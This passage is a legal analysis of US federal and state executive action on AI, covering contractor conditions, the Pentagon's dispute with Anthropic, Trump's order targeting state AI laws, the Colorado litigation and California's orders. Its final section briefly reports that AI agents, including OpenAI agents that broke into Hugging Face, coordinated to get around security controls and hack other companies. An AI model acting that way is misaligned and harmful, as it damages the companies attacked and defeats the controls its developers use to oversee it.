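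The hardest test of the president's power over contractors came in September 2021, when President Biden required them to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and finish contracts on time. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits upheld injunctions against the mandate. The Fifth Circuit worried that a president could use the same logic to order contractors' employees to lose weight, since obesity also causes absences. The Ninth Circuit found the link between vaccination and contract performance sufficient in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), but vacated its decision after Biden ended the mandate. Appeals courts later split again over Biden's minimum wage for contractors, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

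A condition is therefore safest when it describes what the government is buying, and harder to defend when officials need several steps of reasoning to connect it to a better or cheaper purchase.

### The order on "woke AI"

Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, sets a condition on the product agencies buy. It tells them to buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if it follows two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

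The White House budget office turned this into purchasing instructions in memorandum M-26-04, on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. A vendor must ordinarily supply:

- an acceptable use policy
- documentation of the model, such as a summary of its training, abilities and limits
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

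An agency that wants more information can ask about the hidden instructions that steer the model or request the results of tests for political bias. The order directs officials to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

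Under the *Kahn* test, the truth-seeking principle is easy to defend, because an inaccurate model is a bad purchase. It is also reasonable to want neutrality in a tool that drafts government letters. But compliance is hard to judge, because nearly all of the required evidence concerns how the vendor built and documented the model, and officials can disagree about whether a particular answer is neutral or dogmatic. That uncertainty matters to vendors because the False Claims Act allows triple damages against a company that knowingly makes a false statement material to a government payment.

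The order does not apply to models that companies sell to private customers. A developer could sell a neutral version to the government and an openly partisan one to everyone else. It may well decide that maintaining two versions costs too much and sell everyone the one that meets the federal terms, but the order does not require this.

If Trump tried to extend the condition to a vendor's other products, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) would be a legal obstacle. Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for but could not use the money to control what recipients said outside the program.

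### How the government cut off Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also began with a contract term. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military customers but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026).

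The government responded without an executive order. At 3:47 that afternoon, Trump posted on his social media platform that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Federal officials treated Trump's post as an instruction. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it.

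On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove the company's products within 180 days and to bar contractors from using them in work for the department. Anthropic challenged one designation before Judge Lin in California and the other before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

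| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |

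Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary planning to subvert anything. The Pentagon had warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued instead that a future version might arrive already compromised. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it. She also found that section 3252 did not let Hegseth forbid defense contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

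In Washington, the wording of section 4713 helped the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, that this can deny the military a function, and that the company's good intentions made no difference. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

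Judge Karen Henderson dissented, in an opinion excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026). She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts because it ends a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier likewise faulted the majority for relying on a dictionary over Congress's own account of the threat. Henderson's reading is better because, if any change that limits a product's function counted as manipulation, the earlier verbs would add almost nothing, and the Pentagon could designate nearly any AI supplier whose model has a safety filter.

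Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin expressly left it free to do, but a weaker reason to label the first one a national security risk.

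### Retaliation as a limit on buying power

The First Amendment protects contractors from punishment for their opinions. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a county could not end a trash hauler's contract in retaliation for his criticism of the county, though courts must give some weight to the government's interests as a contracting party. Both courts in the Anthropic dispute agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the government had seriously harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether the speech caused the harm.

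The D.C. Circuit majority concluded from the timeline that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused the clause. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. Negotiations continued after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only once Anthropic refused the clause.

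Lin gave more weight to the Pentagon's own explanation. Anthropic's usage limits had been in place for two years, during which the company received a top-secret facility clearance and steady praise. The four-page memorandum behind the designation listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The day after the designation, the memorandum's author, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

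The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone did not provoke the exclusion. It doesn't show that the refusal alone did, and Michael's memorandum suggests that it did not. The majority's account is most plausible for the decision it reviewed, which kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. It would not explain the broader measures challenged before Lin, because a fear that Claude might fail in combat gives the federal housing finance regulator no reason to stop using it.

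The breadth of the measures also affected the legal test. Lin held that the government has leeway as a contracting party but loses it when it acts as a sovereign. She found that a permanent ban across all agencies, combined with a boycott by private companies, was a sovereign act, and added that the measures would have failed even with the leeway.

However, Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using Claude, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his authority. His ban failed because it was retaliatory and gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. A president who told agencies to drop a product for a documented technical reason, without threats or insults, would be in a much stronger position.

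The two rulings leave Anthropic partly excluded from government contracts. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin's ruling stops the agencies that carried out Trump's ban from enforcing it. It also removes Hegseth's ban on defense contractors doing business with Anthropic that is unrelated to their Pentagon work. Agencies still don't have to buy anything from Anthropic.

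On October 13, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the judges and the importance of the question make a rehearing more likely.

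### California's order N-5-26

Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on March 30, 2026, a month after the posts about Anthropic. It gives California's Department of General Services, which oversees state purchasing, and its Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. That deadline fell on July 28. In the certifications, vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against:

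- illegal content, such as sexual images of children
- harmful bias in their models
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance and discrimination

An attestation is weaker than an audit because the vendor describes its own work. It still has some value because a false statement could expose the company to a claim under California's False Claims Act. But the order calls only for recommendations and changes no contract by itself, so vendors have nothing new to attest to until the departments add a certification to their bidding documents.

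Newsom also ordered recommendations on suspending contractors found by a court to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. In an almost direct response to the Anthropic dispute, he told the state's chief information security officer to review federal supply-chain designations. If one looks improper, California's departments can get guidance on how to keep buying from the company. The state can do this because the two federal statutes govern federal purchases, not California's choice of software for its own offices.

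### When a state stops being a buyer

Federal law overrides conflicting state regulation, but it often doesn't restrict a state that is only managing its own purchases. Two Supreme Court cases illustrate the difference.

In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Wisconsin's policy of refusing for three years to buy from any company that had broken federal labor law three times within five years. The state argued that it was only choosing its suppliers. The Court found that the policy was meant to punish lawbreakers, whatever they sold and however well they made it, and that Congress had already set the penalties for breaking labor law.

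In *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders*, the *Boston Harbor* case of 1993, a Massachusetts agency cleaning up a polluted harbor required every contractor on the project to accept a labor agreement that banned strikes for ten years. The Court, again unanimous, allowed this. The agency wanted one large job finished on time, as a private owner would, and its condition ended with the job.

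Most of N-5-26 looks more like *Boston Harbor*. A state department that uses a model to assess benefit claims has an interest in whether the model discriminates. The suspension proposal is closer to *Gould*, since it would penalize a company for past misconduct that may be unrelated to the product it is selling. The proposal would be most vulnerable if the misconduct broke a federal statute with its own penalties.

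### A hard case: audits of every model

Suppose a president barred agencies from buying anything from a developer that does not allow outside safety audits of all its models, including models the government does not use.

The president's lawyers would argue that a developer's models are not really separate products. A flaw in Claude Fable 5 could easily be a flaw in Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model. The same employees and computer systems may also protect the weights of everything the company makes. Purchasing officers already examine a bidder's overall finances and record. Company-wide conditions also have precedent. The wage standards in *Kahn* covered more than work on federal contracts, as did President Johnson's 1965 order against job discrimination by contractors, which stood for almost sixty years until Trump revoked it.

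These arguments are convincing for a model that shares weights or security systems with one the government buys, but much less so for an unrelated model that predicts the weather for farmers. Auditing the weather model might protect the public, but the 1949 act concerns economical purchasing, and the extra audits could raise prices and drive away bidders. Under the reasoning of the vaccine cases, the order would probably fail in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits. It would have a fair chance in the D.C. Circuit, where *Kahn* is still the leading precedent. A careful president would limit the audits to purchased models, models built from the same base, and the company's general security.

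Free speech would be less of a problem if the auditors tested whether models can hack or help with biological weapons, because a developer could pass without professing any belief. If the auditors graded political opinions in products for private customers, the order would conflict with the *Open Society* ruling.

A governor who issued the same order might face fewer federal obstacles. The 1949 act does not apply to states, and *Gould* applies only when a state's condition conflicts with federal law. Congress has passed no law on safety audits of frontier models. A developer could still argue that the state was burdening interstate commerce. States have wide freedom when they act as buyers or sellers, but in *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984) the Supreme Court refused to let Alaska use its timber sales to control what buyers did with the wood afterward. An audit rule that treated local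 and out-of-state developers alike would be easier to defend than Alaska's rule, which required processing within the state. The governor would also need authority under state purchasing law. If Congress later passed a law that left audits to developers' choice, the order would have the same weakness as Clinton's order on strikers.

Either order would also have to matter enough to developers to change their behavior. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, which a large developer could give up. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it, including the ban on dealings with defense contractors, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A government gains much more leverage when its conditions affect a supplier's sales to private customers, but courts are also most likely to treat those conditions as regulation.

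## Federal orders directed at state AI laws

A president has some leverage over companies that sell to the government but much less over states. Governors and state legislators do not work for the president, who can neither veto nor repeal a state law. Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, therefore targets state AI laws indirectly. It directs federal officials to sue states, withhold grants from them, look for federal powers that might override their laws, and ask Congress for a national law.

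### Preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" but does not mention executive orders.

Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts also find preemption by implication if nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or if federal rules cover a field so thoroughly that they leave no room for state ones. An agency's regulation can have the same effect, but only within the authority Congress delegated to it.

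In the memorandum that failed in *Medellín v. Texas*, President George W. Bush tried to override state law by directing state courts to review the convictions of certain Mexican nationals, even where state rules barred another challenge. An order can override state law when the president has legal authority over its subject. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), the Supreme Court accepted that an order on federal employees' unions could override state libel law because the president had authority over the federal workforce. No statute gives a president comparable authority over private AI development.

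Trump's order does not claim to preempt state law by itself, as Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. His analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, treats the order as a set of instructions meant to make preemption easier later.

### The moratorium that the Senate rejected

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress declined to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to broadband grants. According to Bullock, its final drafts would have put a state's existing grants at risk only if the state accepted money from a new $500 million fund. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. On July 1, 2025,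 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

The Senate's vote against a ten-year moratorium on all state AI laws resembles Congress's refusal to authorize plant seizures, which weakened Truman's position in the steel seizure case. But the vote does not forbid the president to sue over a particular state law that is unconstitutional. It weakens the legal case for the order's grant conditions more, because the condition Trump is trying to attach to broadband money is much like the one the Senate removed.

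### The order's instructions

The order, as the Federal Register printed it, assigns these tasks:

| Official | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| Secretary of commerce | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| Secretary of commerce | Make listed states ineligible for part of their broadband money | March 11, 2026 |
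| All agencies | Consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants | None |
| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the list appears |
| Chairman of the FTC | Explain when consumer protection law preempts state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| Two presidential advisers | Recommend legislation to Congress | None |

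The Commerce Department's list matters mainly because other tasks depend on it. Without it, no state can be excluded from the broadband money under the order, and the FCC has no deadline. The list must include any laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs" and any that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Listing a law does not invalidate it, since "onerous" is a policy judgment and not a legal test, so the state may keep enforcing it.

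When the March deadline arrived, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) could not confirm the contents of either the Commerce list or the FTC's statement. The FTC published a proposal in July. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has published its list.

### Suing over interstate commerce

The task force may challenge state laws on any ground the attorney general considers sound, but it can win only on grounds that already exist in law. The order names preemption by existing federal regulations and interference with interstate commerce as two such grounds.

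The preemption claim is weak because few federal regulations deal with AI, and the voluntary testing in Executive Order 14409 imposes no duty that a state law could contradict. Bullock adds that a company facing high costs from a plainly preempted law could have sued without the Justice Department's help.

The commerce claim relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against it or burden it excessively, even when Congress has not legislated. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz applied this doctrine to AI in September 2025. A developer usually offers one model to the whole country, so a rule made in California or New York affects users in Ohio. The firm argues that the burden on commerce is excessive if the rule is expensive and its safety benefits are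 doubtful.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes this a hard case to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, yet the Supreme Court upheld the ban, mainly because the ban treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike. Bullock concludes that nondiscriminatory laws are generally safe. That is slightly too confident, because six justices left in place an older test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which courts can strike down a neutral law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Four of the six thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden.

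Even under *Pike*, the claim is weak against a frontier-safety law such as California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. *Pike* concerned an Arizona rule on where to pack cantaloupes, and the Court noted that the rule was not a safety law. Several leading developers are based in California, so SB 53 hardly shifts its costs onto outsiders. A judge would also have to decide how much reducing the chance of a rare disaster is worth, a judgment courts usually leave to legislatures. A law that exempted a state's own developers would be much easier to attack.

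### The First Amendment claim

Developers have a better argument under the First Amendment, because the California and New York laws make them publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the ruling on social media companies' reports about hate speech, applies more readily to published safety plans than to the confidential reports Biden required. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit also held that California probably could not make websites assess and report the risk that they would expose children to harmful content.

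Both cases, though, involved lawful speech that people disagree about. A frontier-safety plan describes how a company tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons and what it does about them. Bullock notes that every frontier developer already publishes the kind of plan SB 53 requires, so a developer would have difficulty showing that the requirement changes what it says. Incident reporting is even safer from a First Amendment challenge, since the reports resemble the accident reports that many industries file. The First Amendment would be a much bigger obstacle for a state that dictated what a model may say about politics or history.

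*President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, also concluded that the Justice Department's challenges "appear unlikely to be successful". The firm advises many large companies, and many of its clients would benefit if the challenges succeeded, so its opinion counts for more than the same opinion from a state official.

Neither the task force nor any developer is known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A leaked draft of the order criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion", but Trump signed a version without either passage. Bullock took the change as a sign that a federal attack on such laws was now probable rather than virtually certain. The administration has since started testing frontier models itself, which makes it more awkward for officials to call the safety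 reports that states require onerous.

The department has been more willing to help companies that had already sued. In August 2026 it backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude images of people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without joining the case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In November the department formed another AI task force with a different job, coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

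### The Colorado case

The main test of the order so far involves a law on discrimination rather than frontier safety. Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It could apply to a simple program that scores loan applications. It is the only state law mentioned in Trump's order, which claims that it "may even force AI models to produce false results".

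xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) sets out its main claims:

- **Free speech:** the law compels speech and discriminates by viewpoint.
- **Interstate commerce:** the law regulates companies outside Colorado and burdens trade between states.
- **Vagueness:** key provisions are too unclear to follow.
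- **Equal protection:** the law treats people differently by race, sex and similar traits.

The free speech claim is the most ambitious. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado's law would force it to change its training data and the hidden instructions that steer the model, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. If courts accepted this argument, almost any state rule about how to build a model, including safety rules, would raise a First Amendment question.

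About two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case. It alleged that Colorado's law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent even unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination" (Justice Department, 2026). The department relied on neither of the grounds named in Trump's order, perhaps because a 1964 civil rights statute lets the attorney general join private suits over equal protection.

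Federal employment law has allowed claims over unintended racial disparities since the 1970s, so a court that accepted the first half of that argument and found such liability unconstitutional would endanger federal law too. The exemption is easier to challenge, because Colorado treated discrimination differently depending on its purpose. Colorado could answer that it only left this conduct unregulated and ordered nobody to discriminate. Neither half of the argument could be used against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not deal with group differences.

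No court has ruled on any of these claims. The judge let the department join the lawsuit, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The parties then asked for a pause because Colorado's legislators were considering a new law, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Colorado may not punish violations that occur before the court decides whether to block the law, or in the 14 days after that decision.

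In May, Colorado repealed SB 24-205 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people. It lets people correct inaccurate personal data these systems use, as the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains. EPIC, a privacy group, found that the new law dropped many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

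The detailed rules were still a draft when Weiser's office held a hearing on October 26. Earlier that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement remained suspended. Under Chung's order, xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for an injunction and, if necessary, rewrite its complaint.

Trump's order and xAI's lawsuit probably made Colorado's rewrite of its 2024 AI law more urgent, but they were not the only causes. The National Law Review attributed the rewrite partly to pressure from the Trump administration, and Colorado's own officials had doubts about the law long before the order. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had signed the law, supported the federal moratorium in 2025, and legislators had already postponed the law's start date. A policy group that Polis formed released a draft replacement on March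 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued.

### Broadband money and other grants

Bullock thinks the grant conditions could affect state legislation more than any other part of the order. They mainly target the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, for which Congress provided $42.45 billion in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. S&P Global reported in March 2026 that about $21 billion of this was going toward building networks. The order targets the other half, known as non-deployment funds.

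Congress may attach conditions to its grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold five percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the grant, and the financial pressure must not amount to compulsion. Congress had written the *Dole* condition into a statute. It gave the broadband money to states by formula, however, and did not authorize the executive to withhold that money over AI laws.

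The order tries to connect state AI rules to networks by arguing that a patchwork of rules threatens both the networks and the "growth of AI applications" that use them. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, and he is right about frontier-safety laws, because having to publish a safety plan does not make it harder to lay cable. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island struck down similar conditions that required states to help with immigration enforcement to get transportation grants. The judge found that the Transportation Department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions.

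States would find it harder to challenge broadband decisions in court. Congress exempted decisions about this program from the Administrative Procedure Act, and the program's statute lets judges overturn them only for reasons such as corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state could still argue that the agency acted entirely outside its powers, but, as with export controls, such claims rarely succeed.

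A state might also give in before a court decides, because a lawsuit could delay its money for years. This pressure is greatest on poorer rural states. California and New York can more easily do without the money, so the condition would be least effective in the states with the most important frontier-safety laws.

The order also directs agencies to consider conditions on other discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that state and local governments receive from Washington each year. A state that already has a disfavored law could get a grant by signing a binding promise not to enforce the law during the grant period. State officials could then stop enforcing a law without a vote of the legislature, though private citizens could still sue under any law that gives them that right. The legal objections vary by grant because Congress gave agencies more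 discretion over some programs than others.

### The two commissions

The order directs the FCC to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, which a valid federal regulation could do. This is the only instruction to an agency that might also replace state rules with a federal one.

Congress gave the FCC power over communications, not AI, which makes it hard for the commission to preempt state AI laws. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that even broadband internet access is not a "telecommunications service" under the Communications Act, and a chatbot resembles telephone service less than broadband does. The FCC also cannot preempt state laws simply by deciding that nobody should regulate a subject, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that the commission has no power to preempt where it has no authority to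 regulate. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who supports preemption, called an attempt to use the Communications Act this way "a Quixotic exercise in futility" (quoted in Bullock).

In a proposed policy statement in July 2026, the FTC reasoned that AI companies lead customers to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly slants its model toward an ideological goal deceives them. The FTC (2026) argued that a state law requiring such slanting would conflict with the federal ban on deception, and that federal law would override the state law "to the extent it conflicts". It used Colorado as its example.

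The proposal has a weakness that nearly defeats the case for preemption. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that a company could avoid liability by telling users clearly and prominently what its model aims to do. A company that adjusted its model to comply with Colorado law could therefore tell its customers and obey both laws. The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to federal policy because the adjustments are hard to disclose fully, but that claim is much weaker. Bullock also doubts that the 2024 law required any adjustment, since it covered only discrimination that was already unlawful.

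A policy statement does not have the force of a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration that federal law preempted certain lawsuits over drug labels. The digital rights group EFF (2026) also objected that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by becoming the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. The comment period closed on July 31, and the commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even if it does, the theory would hardly affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because publishing a safety plan does not require a model to give false answers.

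### The request to Congress

Only the last instruction leads to a body that can clearly preempt state AI laws. The order directed David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, and the president's science adviser to recommend a national framework. It barred them from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers (except for general permitting reforms) or a state government's own purchases and use of AI. Newsom's purchasing order, N-5-26, would fall under the last exception.

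These exceptions apply only to the recommendation. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* quotes Sacks as promising, "Kid safety, we're going to protect," but the order does not bind the Justice Department to that promise.

The White House released its framework on March 20, 2026. It recommended that Congress limit states' power to set their own rules for AI developers, according to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* (2026). The framework has no effect on state law unless Congress enacts it.

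### Fifty rulebooks or none

The order's policy argument is that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies, especially startups that can't afford large legal departments. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to a count that S&P Global cites. An employer that uses AI to screen applicants in both Colorado and Connecticut will have to follow Colorado's rules from January 2027 and different disclosure rules in Connecticut from October. A well-meaning law can also impose large costs that nobody has measured. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of its new rules' cost to businesses.

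Supporters of state laws answer that there is no federal rulebook to replace the states' rules. The Center for Humane Technology's *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption* argued that people already struggle to get legal help for harms such as AI-enabled fraud, and that the order would make such harms harder to address. Many state officials also want a national law. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

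The case for uniform rules is strongest for laws like Colorado's, which reach thousands of ordinary businesses. It is weaker for frontier safety laws, which regulate a few rich companies that can often use the same safety plan in several states. A count of 145 laws also overstates the burden on any one company, because many AI laws cover narrow subjects such as election deepfakes or a state's own use of AI. But even frontier developers would have a real problem if two states made contradictory demands about how to train or release the same model.

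The timing is harder to defend. The order calls for a national standard but tells officials to act against state laws "until such a national standard exists". If they succeeded before Congress passed one, only general laws, such as those on fraud and discrimination, would cover what those state laws had regulated. Congress could avoid that gap by putting the federal requirements and the preemption clause in the same statute.

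## Governors' orders on the safety of AI models

While Trump's officials looked for ways to stop state AI laws, Newsom used an executive order to strengthen California's. He signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on September 18, 2026, after disclosures that AI agents had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies. The order gives three instructions, none of which requires anything of AI developers. Two speed up laws that the Legislature had just passed. In the third, Newsom asks for advice on stricter rules, including a "kill switch" for frontier models.

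### N-9-26 item by item

All three instructions go to the Government Operations Agency, a cabinet-level body that oversees state purchasing and technology.

| Item | Instruction | Deadline | Can the governor do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write and post the application rules and criteria for independent verification organizations (SB 813) | May 1, 2027 | Yes, a statute already gives the agency this job |
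| 2 | Complete the first steps toward a registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) | December 1, 2027 | Yes, for the same reason |
| 3(a) | Advise on placing verification organizations inside large developers' labs | November 16, 2026 | Only the advice |
| 3(b) | Advise on having outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments | November 16, 2026 | Only the advice |
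| 3(c) | Advise on a kill switch that a verification organization tests on an ongoing basis | November 16, 2026 | Only the advice |
| 3(d) | Advise on counting more loss-of-control events as critical safety incidents | November 16, 2026 | Only the advice |

SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organizations, which assess AI models and systems for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, who check whether a system complies with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

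Newsom can tell the agency to work faster on both laws because its secretary reports to him. But his term ends on January 4, 2027, so both deadlines fall under his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra could change the dates or revoke the order, though he could not repeal the statutes. Under the order's usual closing clause, an organization that wants certification can't sue just because the agency misses the May date. However, California courts can order an agency to perform a clear statutory duty.

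A governor can ask for advice about anything, but no California statute lets a governor impose new duties on private companies outside an emergency, as the measures in item 3 would. Newsom could get weaker versions of the first three measures without the Legislature. California could make outside verification a condition of its own AI purchases, or ask developers to let auditors in voluntarily, as CAISI does with its tests. A developer could refuse either and still sell to other customers.

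Even a weaker version of item 3(d) would not help much, because SB 53, California's 2025 frontier safety law, defines a critical safety incident, and a governor can't rewrite that definition. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only under narrow conditions. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) described hundreds of agents coordinating to get around security controls. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials judged the incident to be below the state's reporting threshold.

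The proposals also depend on item 1, because a verification organization can't test a kill switch or work inside a lab until the state certifies it. The agency has until May 2027 just to post the criteria. Even if the Legislature passed the whole package in January, California would need many more months to put the checks in place.

### Orders, studies and statutes since 2023

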